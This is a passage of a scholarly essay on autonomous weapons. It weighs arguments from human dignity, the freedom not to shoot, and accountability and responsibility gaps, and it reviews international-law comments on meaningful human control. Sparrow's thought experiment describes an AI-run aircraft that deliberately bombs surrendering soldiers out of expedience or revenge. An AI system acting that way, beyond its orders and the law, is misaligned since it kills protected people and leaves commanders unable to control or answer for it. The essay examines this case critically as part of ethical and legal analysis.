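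Heyns requires deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not a separate human decision for every shot. Suppose an enemy commander is in a building with civilians. Instead of bombing the building, a person could pick out the commander and send in a weapon that attacks only him, soon after deployment and within that confined space. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control. Premise 4 is therefore a matter of degree for him, and an earlier decision can be enough if it was specific and recent.

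A third version is about compassion. The UN Human Rights Committee, in its comment on the right to life, says that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. A soldier who feels compassion may spare someone whom the law would let him kill. But soldiers also feel rage and contempt. Heller complains about idealised soldiers and insists, in a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, that anyone who counts the acts of compassion must also count the times a soldier shows none and intentionally kills a civilian.

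If we judge the compassion version by counting lives, it holds only if human emotions prevent more deaths than they cause, which could be true or false. Shany and Shereshevsky have some sympathy for this version, but they look for an argument that would hold even if emotions caused more deaths than they prevented.

### The freedom not to shoot

They find it in a story George Orwell told about the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admits he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at a hundred yards, but says the trousers were part of the reason. He had come to shoot at Fascists, and "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'" but a fellow creature.

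The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this and similar stories in *Just and Unjust Wars*. No rule of war forbids killing a soldier who looks funny or is taking a bath. Walzer nevertheless thinks that soldiers who refuse to kill such a person show what it means to say that someone has a right to life, which is to recognise them as a creature as valuable as oneself.

Alex Leveringhaus, another philosopher, concludes that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". Shany and Shereshevsky adopt this argument and add that the law of war permits soldiers to kill certain people but never requires them to kill anyone. It leaves the decision to the soldier and the chain of command, who may hold their fire out of pity, on principle, or for no reason they could explain.

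In practice, an attack has to be lawful, and somebody has to be willing to carry it out. Heyns describes this willingness as a separate threshold, and gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came across a damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

An autonomous weapon removes the second test. If its programmers have told it to attack whatever the law allows, it attacks every lawful target it finds. Soldiers have never killed everyone the law allows them to kill, and the law developed alongside that restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that armies would go from using permissible force selectively to using all of it, all the time. Even without breaking any rules, such a weapon could therefore kill more people than an army that broke some.

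Autonomous weapons could kill fewer people wrongfully than soldiers would and still kill more people overall. Suppose that, over a campaign, soldiers would spare 20 enemy fighters whom they could lawfully have killed, and that autonomous weapons would spare none of them but would wrongly kill 15 fewer civilians. The weapons would then kill five more people in total, but an audit of wrongful deaths alone would count only the reduction in civilian deaths.

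The argument so far is about consequences, though different ones from those in the safety argument. Shany and Shereshevsky also make an argument about agency. They think people need to believe that nobody's future is fixed in advance, and that this belief is part of human dignity. While a human holds the weapon, the target can hope, and the soldier can remain more than a part in a machine. They say that neither the person who deploys an autonomous weapon nor the person who faces it can reasonably believe that things might still go differently.

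Shany and Shereshevsky accept that other considerations can outweigh their argument, particularly if the weapons do dramatically better than soldiers and considerably reduce suffering. They claim only to have made the weapons harder to justify. They also accept that the argument would be weaker if engineers one day built a weapon that imitated human restraint and held its fire where the law would let it shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that states plan to build one, and they warn that a weapon that imitated human behaviour might imitate fear and revenge too.

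However, the freedom that the law of war leaves open belongs largely to the army and its commanders, who order soldiers to fire and may punish those who refuse. A commander can still use that freedom by not activating the weapon, or by forbidding it to attack retreating troops. With such a weapon, the army does lose the freedom of the last person in the chain, who sees things that the commander did not expect and could hardly have given orders about, such as the man Orwell saw holding up his trousers.

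The argument also requires little human control. Shany and Shereshevsky apply it to decision-support systems and conclude that these mostly meet its requirements, because the soldier who reads the recommendation can still reject it. For them, the formal ability to choose is enough, even if automation bias means that the soldier rarely uses it. They call the extent of such deference an open empirical question, and the studies they cite have mixed results. Horowitz and Kahn found that members of the public trusted highly trained humans more than highly trained AI, but trusted poorly trained AI more than poorly trained humans. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that national security experts were less likely to start military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence.

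A reviewer who approves every name on a list would therefore satisfy this version of the argument, even though she prevents no deaths. Shany and Shereshevsky accept this and leave the accuracy of such systems to other arguments. But if she never refuses, it is hard to see what the people on the list gain from her formal ability to do so, except perhaps the possibility that she might.

### Testing the premises on other killings

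Orwell's story is a good test of premise 1. If he had shot the man, he would have broken no law, and few people would say that he had violated the man's right to life. So the man had no right to mercy, but at most a right to have the decision made by someone capable of it. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains something similar to this odd-sounding right. It gives anyone sentenced to death the right to seek a pardon, without guaranteeing that it will be granted.

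But the prisoner knows about his sentence and can ask for mercy, while the running man presumably had no idea that Orwell was watching him. If a machine had shot him, it would not have taken away any hope he had at that moment. The machine would have wronged him only if he had a claim to a certain kind of decision whether or not he knew about it.

A landmine fails premises 2 to 4 more obviously than any autonomous weapon does. It reacts to weight, and nobody decides who will step on it. If the human-decision argument is sound, then every mine that kills a soldier violates his right to life. Some defenders may welcome this result. But according to Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, campaigners won the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines by presenting them as weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, which is a version of the safety argument, not the human-decision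 argument. If a fenced and marked minefield could only ever kill an invading army, it seems much less clear that the state that laid it would violate the invaders' right to life.

Long-range artillery is a problem for premise 4. A gun crew fires at map coordinates many kilometres away. They cannot see the people there, and they cannot call the shell back. Those people have no better chance of appealing to anyone's humanity than if a robot had fired. If artillery is still acceptable, the reason must be that some person decided to hit that place at that time. But a commander decides almost as much as the gunners do when she sends an autonomous weapon to attack any armed men it finds in one small valley during the next ten minutes.

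Shany and Shereshevsky raise much the same problem against earlier versions of the argument. They ask what morally separates the soldier's decision from that of the people who programmed and deployed the weapon, if the target is lawful either way. They answer that the difference is the chance of a last-minute change of heart, which lasts until someone fires a shell or activates an autonomous weapon (or longer, if they can call the weapon off). On this view, an autonomous weapon that searches for a week is much worse than a shell, but one that searches for ten minutes is only slightly worse. This fits Heyns's example of the commander in the building, but it does not support a sharp moral distinction between autonomous weapons and other weapons.

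Heyns also mentions a stricter idea, that a person may put others at risk only while at risk himself. That would explain what is wrong with autonomous weapons, but it would also rule out remote-controlled drones and much artillery. Heyns says only that one could argue for it.

A soldier may kill from hatred, shooting an enemy whom the law allows him to shoot and enjoying it. He can grasp the value of a life, so he meets premise 2 if it requires only that ability. Heyns seems to accept that the ability is enough, since he says that some humans lack the relevant qualities but that machines can never have them. Shany and Shereshevsky accept it explicitly, saying that the choice need not involve any good feeling. The hateful soldier then meets his victim's claim, while an accurate machine does not. It is hard to believe that he shows his victim more respect than the machine would.

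The alternative is to require soldiers to actually think about the value of the life they are taking. The soldier who kills out of hatred then violates the right too, and so do frightened soldiers who shoot by reflex and bored ones who have stopped thinking about that value. On this reading, keeping a human in control does not ensure that anyone's right is respected, and a ban on autonomous weapons would protect the right only some of the time.

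A robot programmed to hold its fire when a soldier is bathing, half dressed or carrying a wounded friend would have spared the man Orwell chose not to shoot. Such programming would answer the objection that autonomous weapons kill whenever the law permits, at least in the situations the engineers foresaw. But it may do nothing to address the objection that these weapons kill without choosing to. Shany and Shereshevsky note that the restraint would itself be pre-scripted, so they are unsure how far it would answer the part of their argument about agency.

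Suppose the engineers also install a random number generator, which makes the robot spare one lawful target in fifty. Its victims can now hope, and nobody can say in advance who will live. Shany and Shereshevsky value the possibility that a soldier might spare someone on "sheer whim", and the generator gives the target much the same possibility. But surely nobody would think that it restored his dignity. Heyns points out that real autonomous weapons are already somewhat unpredictable, and he does not count this in their favour. So an open future matters only if it is open because someone might respond to the person in front of them. The argument then depends again on something close to compassion, or at least on the ability to see the target as a fellow creature, and it still faces the problem of soldiers who have this ability and do not use it.

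### Objections to the argument

Heller thinks the argument gets its priorities wrong. He calls it ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties and less unnecessary suffering among combatants, as he says Leveringhaus and others do. He suggests that the kind of error that killed a civilian makes no difference to her.

Heyns replies that people who believe in human rights do not always choose whatever saves the most lives. They oppose torture even where it would reveal the location of a bomb, and beyond a certain point they oppose mass surveillance even if it would prevent attacks. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court based its decision partly on the dignity of the people on board.

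These examples show that numbers are not all that matters. But in each of them the state would do something terrible to one person to help others, and the prohibition protects that person. A ban on autonomous weapons does not protect the enemy soldier from death, because a human soldier will try to kill him instead. It only ensures that a person makes the decision to kill him. If human soldiers make more mistakes, more civilians will die, and civilians could reasonably ask why they should die for that.

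Shany and Shereshevsky's first caveat is a better reply to Heller. If the claim to a human decision is weighty but not absolute, a slightly more accurate weapon does not justify overriding it, though a much more accurate one might. Shany and Shereshevsky do not say how much more accurate it would have to be. Still, Heller's objection then applies only to the absolute version of the claim, which Heyns does seem to hold, since he would rule out full autonomy even where it clearly saved lives.

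The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity is relevant to whether a machine may decide to kill. According to Sharkey's summary of his 2016 chapter, Birnbacher complains that people stretch the word to cover all of morality or apply it to the human species as a whole. He thinks dignity belongs to individuals and consists of a few minimum rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated and the right not to be used merely as a means. In his view, a machine's decision to kill does not in itself humiliate anybody. Autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in constant dread, but so can remote-controlled missiles and drones.

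Sharkey relays an anonymous reviewer's reply that each time someone hands a decision to kill over to a machine, they might violate the dignity of the individual whom the decision is about, so the argument need not mention the human species. This answers one of Birnbacher's objections, but it assumes that handing over the decision is demeaning, which he denies.

A defender might do better with an example. Suppose a judge secretly tosses a coin to choose between two fair prison sentences. The prisoner never finds out and feels no humiliation, but the judge still seems to have wronged him. So people can have claims about how others decide their fate that don't depend on the outcome or on how it feels. This is a good defence of the general idea behind premise 1. But the coin toss is wrong because the judge ignores every reason that bears on the case, whereas an accurate weapon's targeting does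 depend on some of those reasons, namely the ones that make someone a lawful target. The example supports a claim to a decision based on relevant reasons, and a defender would still have to show that only a human can consider enough of them.

Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity, but she objects to relying on this to argue for a ban. One problem is that "dignity" has several meanings. A prisoner in a concentration camp has lost his dignity in one sense but still has it in another, in which nobody can take it from him. The other problem is that the objection applies to more than autonomous weapons, since war in general arguably offends against dignity, and so does any weapon that causes extreme suffering. She would rather base the case for a ban mainly on what machines cannot do, such as reliably telling civilians from combatants.

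Rosert and Sauer answer that many important legal concepts are vague, including "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". This is true, but lawyers agree about many clear cases of civilians, whereas people disagree about whether dignity covers the very case at issue. Rosert and Sauer also recommend the dignity argument partly for tactical reasons. They expect it to appeal to the public, and the claim that the weapons are indiscriminate could become obsolete if software improves. These reasons don't bear on whether the argument is correct.

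Defenders of this view have a stronger answer to the charge that autonomous weapons are not special. They can argue that with other weapons, however cruel, a human being still decides to kill. Sharkey lists this as one possible view and does not refute it. Defenders can also admit that landmines share the fault, since the objection to autonomous weapons is no weaker if it also applies to landmines.

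According to Shany and Shereshevsky, Linda Eggert (2024) challenges on moral grounds the "widespread faith" in meaningful human control. The soldier who kills from hatred gives one reason to share her doubt, because he fully controls his weapon and this does his victim no good. The best reply is probably that control is necessary but not sufficient. Defenders of the argument need not assume that people will decide well. They claim that unless a person decides, nobody can decide well, and they can support military discipline and punishment as remedies for soldiers who decide badly.

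### Whether a combatant still has the right

If the argument applied only to civilians, it would add little in practice, because an accurate weapon would seldom target them. It therefore has to cover combatants too. Combatants are liable to attack, which means that the ordinary protection against killing does not apply to them while they fight, so they may seem to have no right left for the machine to violate.

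That is too quick, because someone who loses one right keeps the others, as Heyns points out. A state that may lawfully execute a prisoner still may not stone him to death, and the law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, even against soldiers who may lawfully be killed. So a person can be liable to be killed and still have claims about how it is done. But these rules are about pain and cruelty. Heyns himself notes that in war a rocket kills in the same way whether a person or a computer launches it, so he needs a claim that concerns only the decision to kill.

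Birnbacher thinks that combatants have a weaker complaint than civilians, because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. This hardly applies to conscripts. Rosert and Sauer think the difference between combatants and civilians would not matter anyway, because combatants have dignity too, and they criticise other campaigners for implying that killing by machine is acceptable as long as only soldiers die. They also answer the objection that victims are just as dead whoever kills them. They argue that a mindless machine denies its victims recognition as human beings in death, and that the society that sends the machine no longer has to bear the moral burden of killing. The second argument may well be more persuasive, but it concerns the society that kills and not a right of the person who dies.

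It is also doubtful whether the right in question is a right to life. Heyns claims that no computer should have final responsibility for sending someone to prison, and his complaint is almost the same as the one about weapons, even though nobody dies. He even proposes meaningful human control as a guiding principle for artificial intelligence in general, though he treats self-driving cars differently because their designers want them to avoid harm. This suggests that the underlying right is to have a human make grave decisions about oneself, and that life is relevant because death is the gravest case.

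Heyns would reject the choice between life and dignity because he thinks the right to life is a right to a dignified life. The UN Human Rights Committee uses similar language when it says that the right includes an entitlement to "enjoy a life with dignity", but those words most naturally refer to how people live. Heyns extends the idea to how they die by comparing a life to a story, in which the ending affects the meaning of the whole. The comparison is attractive, but a soldier killed by an artillery shell does not obviously have a better ending than one shot by a robot.

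Of the four versions, Asaro's connects most directly to the right to life. If a killing is arbitrary whenever no human mind has considered it, then an autonomous weapon violates the core of the right, and the argument doesn't need to appeal to dignity. By the same reasoning, the landmine in the marked field violates it too. The version based on the freedom not to shoot is the furthest from a right to life in the ordinary sense. It explains how soldiers come to spare people who have no right to be spared, and a state could have good reason to preserve that practice even if nobody could demand it.

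## Answering for a death: investigation, remedy and responsibility

The accountability argument is about what a state owes people after a death, so it does not depend on who decided to kill or on how often machines kill by mistake. It has these steps:

1. The right to life requires the state to investigate deaths that may have been unlawful, and to provide a remedy if they were.
2. The state can do this only if some person can answer for the death.
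3. If a machine kills without meaningful human control, nobody can answer for the death.
4. Therefore the right to life forbids letting machines kill without meaningful human control.

Premise 1 is settled law. Premise 2 holds for only some kinds of responsibility, and whether premise 3 holds depends on what counts as control.

### What an investigation has to find

Morgan (2025), in *Right to life*, separates the procedural duty to investigate under article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights from the substantive right to life. A state can breach one without the other. If police lawfully shoot a gunman and nobody investigates, the state has breached only the procedural duty. Morgan notes that this duty also covers many deaths that don't involve the use of force.

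In November 2016, a train hit and killed a ten-year-old boy near Irpin, in Ukraine. According to Matrix's *Ukraine Found to Have Breached Right to Life in Zayets v Ukraine*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in July 2026 that the authorities had known about the dangers of an unofficial crossing there and had not taken reasonable measures. It also found the investigation so "flagrantly deficient" that it suggested either incompetence or sabotage. Neither finding required proof that anyone meant to kill the boy. A court could presumably apply the same reasoning to a state that let driverless trains run where it knew children crossed the tracks.

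Medical deaths can raise the same duty. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 2* page includes, among its July 2026 cases, a complaint from Moldova about a patient who was paralysed by an anaesthetic at a public clinic and died as a result ten years later. Part of the complaint was that the authorities had not responded adequately and in time to the claims of negligence.

*The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death* (2017), which the UN's human rights office published as a revision of a 1991 manual, sets out the UN's standards for such inquiries. As Just Security explains, they apply to suspicious deaths for which a state may be responsible, such as those its agents may have caused. A state has to investigate any potentially unlawful death that it knows or ought to know about, and even finding out that a death was not suspicious takes some inquiry.

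An investigation into a death need not end with a guilty person. Suppose a bridge collapses and engineers establish that the cause was a flaw that no test could have detected. The families get a true account of what happened, and it would be odd to say that the state had violated anyone's right to life because it found no culprit. An investigation can aim to bring those responsible to justice, as the UN Human Rights Committee requires, and find that no one was responsible.

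Machines could make it easier to establish what happened, because a weapon or a car can record what its sensors registered, while a soldier may forget or lie. It is often harder to establish why it happened. Abbink and colleagues point out that the opacity of neural networks can obscure which people contributed to a malfunction. A family might learn that the software classified their son as a combatant but find that nobody can tell them why.

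### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a police force deploys an armed robot, and it shoots a man holding a phone. His family may want to know whether the state violated his right to life, whether anyone committed a crime, whether anyone owes them compensation, and whether anyone deserves moral blame. These questions can have different answers.

The state's responsibility is the easiest to establish. Because the police are part of the state, the robot's shot is a use of force by the state, and it is unlawful if it was not necessary and proportionate. The European Court ruled against the United Kingdom over the shootings in Gibraltar because of how the authorities had planned the operation, and it did not have to convict anybody of murder. A government could hardly defend itself by saying that no officer had intended the robot to shoot this man, and deploying a weapon that nobody could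 control would strengthen the case against it.

Compensation often doesn't require a guilty mind either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some kinds of legal responsibility, such as strict liability, require only fairly simple causal control. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, even if they were careful. A legislature could apply this rule to the robot's manufacturer or to the police force, and the family would not have to prove that anyone had made a mistake.

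Criminal guilt is harder to establish, since it usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The officer who switched the robot on may never have known that the man with the phone existed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who did not meet these conditions may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court. However, criminal law also punishes some kinds of recklessness and gross carelessness. If tests had shown that the robot confused phones with guns and the officer ignored the results, she could be guilty of a crime, but cases in which everybody took reasonable care are more difficult.

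Moral blame has similar conditions. According to Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the person must be able to make the decision for herself, know enough to make it, and be able to reasonably foresee what will follow. But blame can apply where no law does, so an engineer who kept quiet about her doubts about the robot might still deserve it.

State responsibility and compensation require somebody to give an account and to pay, but this can be a government or a company, whether or not it controlled the particular shot. So premise 2 is not much of an obstacle to machines in these two respects, and the accountability argument has to rely on criminal guilt or moral blame. This is why it matters to Amoroso and Tamburrini that compensation cannot replace punishment. They seem right about massacres, since an army that shot its prisoners and paid their families would not have done enough.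 But if a death was nobody's fault, nobody deserves punishment for it, whether the immediate cause was a machine or a person.

A better version of the argument is that a state should not adopt a technology that turns what would have been crimes into deaths for which nobody is guilty. On this version, some deaths may have no culprit, but a state should not make it impossible to fulfil its own duty to bring wrongdoers to justice.

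### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, gives the best-known argument of this kind. He imagines an aircraft, run by sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It does this deliberately, not because of a malfunction or mistaken identity. Its reason might be that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that it wanted revenge for the destruction of other robots. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame and rejects all of them.

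The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong people, the army took on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

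Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. If she orders artillery fire and a shell lands in the wrong place, she is responsible because she accepted that risk when she gave the order. Sparrow agrees that this is the right view of existing autonomous weapons. But he thinks holding her responsible stops being fair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because her orders then influence what it does but don't determine it.

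The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. Docking a robot's wages or destroying it would not satisfy a grieving relative unless the robot suffered in a way that people could take seriously. If it did, we would have moral obligations to it too. Its destruction would then be as bad as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war.

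Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes decisions that his commander does not control, but the child does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks future robots will be in the same position for a long time, with too much autonomy for their commanders to be responsible for what they do and too little to be responsible themselves.

He thinks this matters because respect for an enemy requires at least that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill him. Otherwise we treat the enemy "like vermin". The dead person's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He also expects wars to become much worse if nobody can prosecute war crimes. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he thinks it is unethical to use a weapon that, by its nature, typically has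 this result. He believes anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason, since no one takes responsibility for who steps on them. An army can punish the commander anyway, but then it is unfair to her instead of to the people the weapon kills.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. His aircraft has something like beliefs, desires and values, and revises them as it learns. A munition that circles until it detects a certain kind of radar has nothing like these, and by his own account its commander can answer for it. But real machines can be unpredictable too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that systems that learn can behave in new ways that nobody can predict precisely, especially in an open environment such as a road.

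Unpredictability probably doesn't excuse the commander either. If tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in every 200 attacks and she orders 400, she should expect about two wrongful attacks, though she doesn't know where they will happen. Although she didn't choose the victims, she decided that the mission was worth two such attacks, and she can explain that decision to a court or to the families. Sparrow finds it peculiar to treat a "smart" weapon like artillery, since people normally think smart weapons are more reliable. But a weapon can be more reliable than artillery and still make some errors that no one can predict.

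Much the same is true of child soldiers. If a child shoots a civilian, the obvious person to blame is the adult who gave him the rifle. Sparrow could reply that the adult is guilty of arming a child, not of that particular killing. This seems right, and it may be all we can say about the commander too. The families would have someone to hold responsible for taking the risk, but perhaps not for the killing itself. The gap would then be largest where the risk was reasonable, because the commander did nothing wrong by taking it.

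Sparrow doubts that requiring human approval would solve the problem for long. Battles are getting faster, and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, so armies will want weapons that work without an operator. Even a person who makes the final decision may depend on a machine for all their information. Sparrow mentions research on cockpit systems that turn radar data into moving icons marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, it is unclear how far we can blame the pilot who relies on it and fires.

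### How someone can answer for a machine that runs alone

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to show that people can be responsible for what a machine does even if nobody was operating it at the time. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary responsibility. On this theory, I am responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is my own. An agoraphobic person fails the first condition if his phobia stops him from going outside to help someone when he knows he should. A brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

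The first becomes the tracking condition. Whether a system responds to moral reasons depends on how it would behave if the circumstances were different, so good behaviour so far is not enough. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon does not track a commander's reason to spare children if it holds fire near them only because of some feature of the places where children usually are.

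The second becomes the tracing condition. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be too drunk to control his car when he hits someone but is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases involving several people and a machine. Pilots normally defer in an emergency to the systems that steer airliners away from collisions. A pilot should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but didn't, responsibility for a crash traces back to him. If he did all he could, it may trace back to an engineer or an inspector. The designers also have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

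Nobody has to intervene in real time, because it is fair to hold a person responsible if she could think beforehand about what the machine would do and decide whether to use it. People can also exercise control by changing the machine's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if road planners gave it a separate lane, away from both.

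Tracing is still quite demanding, because at least one person must both understand what the system can do and realise that others may rightly blame her for what it does. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that only the army is responsible for using it properly, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, and together they know everything they need to know, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is still a responsibility gap because no single person meets the tracing condition.

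For the same reason, they disagree with Roorda, who argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow existing procedures for choosing targets, such as NATO's. Requiring a general to make certain assessments before sending out an autonomous weapon does not make her able to make them. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what she would have to assess, including whether civilians may be near, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over.

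To give people the necessary time, Devitt suggests that commanders could write "advance control directives" for machines that act too fast to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first watch the system in simulation, slowed down or sped up until they could follow each decision. This would probably help with tracing. But the comparison is limited, because a patient's directive has authority over treatment of her own body, while a commander's concerns other people's lives. Careful planning makes the commander answerable for the attack, but it gives the people in the target area no say in it.

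Meeting both conditions doesn't make an attack lawful either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war but uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it does what she wants and she understands it. That is enough for the accountability argument, since a court can convict her.

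### Whether a strict standard amounts to a ban

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, complains that some versions of meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise". If a person must take part in every attack, no weapon may operate autonomously. Wood thinks some campaigners use the attractive phrase "meaningful human control" to get such a ban, though he acknowledges that Human Rights Watch has openly said that only a ban would guarantee control.

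The objection would not matter if the strict standard were correct. A rule that pilots must be able to see in effect bans blind pilots, and this is no criticism of the rule. But the strict standard also rules out systems that few people object to, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, and this does count against it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) make the same point in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, although they favour much stricter control than Wood does. Such defences perform a few set actions in a predictable setting with little risk to civilians, while people watch and can shut them down. Anyone who accepts them must also accept that someone can answer for at least some attacks that nobody approved just before they happened.

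Wood goes further and argues that a weapon can be under meaningful control even if nobody can see or stop it after launch, because the people who deploy it choose its range, how long it runs, where it goes and what counts as a target. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or send it over farmland only at night, when the farmers are asleep and the tanks are still out. If they send it to a building site anyway, they have misused their control, like someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air, and they can answer for the result.

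This works well for accountability, but Wood makes his case easier by assuming that armies act in good faith and by excluding weapons that go on learning after deployment, which are the ones that worried Sparrow. Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection to control at the planning stage also applies here, since civilians may move into the area later, but it is mainly about safety. If the commander should have known that civilians might come, she is answerable for their deaths, but holding her to account does not prevent those deaths.

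Wood also denies that tracking is necessary for control. He describes a clever thermostat that cools his office because he is wearing a thick sweater, although a colleague with a medical condition is about to visit and may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat does not respond to his moral reason to keep the room warm, but he set it, and it is his fault if he forgot about the colleague. This seems right about blame, but he is to blame only because he knew roughly what the thermostat responded to. If it responded to the colour of his sweater without anyone knowing, he would have a good excuse. So a user can be answerable for a machine that does not track every moral reason, but only if it responds to the things she has good reason to think it responds to.

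### A controller or a culprit

Some arrangements leave someone to blame who has no real control. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a driver must stay alert throughout the journey, but the manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do by itself. The car does not check whether he is paying attention, but it shows a message and sounds an alarm when he must intervene.

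Suppose the car fails to recognise a cyclist and sounds the alarm half a second before hitting her. The driver has the authority to brake but no time to do it once the alarm sounds, though a prosecutor could say he was in charge because the manual told him to stay alert. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think a person's responsibility should match both their authority and their ability to control the system, and on that view most of the blame belongs elsewhere. If the alarm had sounded ten seconds earlier while the driver was watching a film, he would deserve a good deal of blame. The people who advertised the car as driving itself might deserve some too, since blaming one person does not reduce the blame others deserve.

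Which of these cases is typical is partly an empirical question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want evidence on whether drivers are able and motivated to do what designers expect of them, and they suggest new training and licences where drivers are not. They also mention a man who died in 2016 when his car, in autonomous mode, mistook a large white truck for sky. The victim was the person supervising the car. Perhaps he should have been watching the road, but even then his family would not know whether anyone should have sold him a car that made it so easy to stop watching.

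Sparrow said that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened. If a court convicts a driver who could not have prevented the death, the family sees someone punished but is misled on both points. The conviction may also end the inquiry too early. If investigators look no further than the driver, the faulty software stays in use and may kill someone else, which the state has a positive obligation to prevent. The driver can also complain that the state punished him for something he could not help.

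Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a way around the unfairness. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but they think a person of sufficiently high standing could accept the blame in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A volunteer has less reason to complain than a driver who never understood what he was agreeing to. People already accept something similar when a minister resigns over a scandal in her department that she did not cause. But resignation is a lighter penalty than prison, and it is doubtful that anyone can deserve prison for another's act merely by offering to take the blame.

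The proposal is more attractive for how it would change commanders' behavior before anyone is killed. A general who knew she would go to prison if a weapon massacred prisoners would want to see its test results, restrict where it went, and refuse to sign for one she did not understand. She would then meet the tracing condition, and her responsibility would no longer depend on having volunteered for it. If the weapon still killed somebody in a way no one could have foreseen, the state would owe the family a true account and compensation, but it is hard to see what the family would gain from imprisoning her.

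## Whether international law already requires human control of weapons

Arguments about safety, human decisions and accountability may show that states ought to keep people in control of weapons, but they do not show that international law already requires it. Does a state break existing law whenever it uses a weapon without meaningful human control? If not, does existing law favour control, for instance by requiring a state to justify giving it up? Should states create the requirement by treaty?

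An answer to one of these questions can undermine an answer to another. A campaigner who calls for a treaty seems to admit that the law does not yet contain the rule, and a government that thinks existing law is enough has a reason not to sign a new treaty. The ICRC takes a middle position. It says humanitarian law already restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers", and it asks for new binding rules.

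### Two comments on the right to life

None of the main human rights treaties mentions autonomous weapons. Human rights law comes closest to a rule about them in two comments by bodies that monitor treaties. In 2015, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, issued its General Comment 3 on the right to life. The comment reportedly makes machine autonomy subject to meaningful human control. In paragraph 65 of its General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and other international law. That paragraph does not mention control.

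Suppose a state has an autonomous weapon that never kills anyone unlawfully. Under the African wording, the state would still have to show that people controlled the weapon. Under the UN wording, the state could argue that the weapon conforms with article 6. Someone who agrees with Heyns could reply that article 6 includes a claim to a human decision. Paragraph 65 does not settle who is right.

The UN paragraph favours human control of weapons but doesn't require it. States "must always consider" how their weapons affect the right to life, but the sentence about autonomous weapons uses only "should". Still, the word "unless" puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. Little evidence compares machines with soldiers, so a state could hardly meet that burden for a weapon that attacks people in a town, though it might for one that shoots down missiles at sea. A state could also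 keep a person in charge and argue that the weapon then doesn't lack human judgment.

Yuval Shany was the Committee's rapporteur for General Comment 36. He and Shereshevsky think that paragraph 65 recommends assessing each weapon's effect on human rights, much like the legal review of new weapons that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires, and does not determine the result in advance. They admit that the Committee identified difficult questions and gave no definitive answers. Heyns, who helped to draft the African comment, was also on the UN Committee when it adopted the weaker wording.

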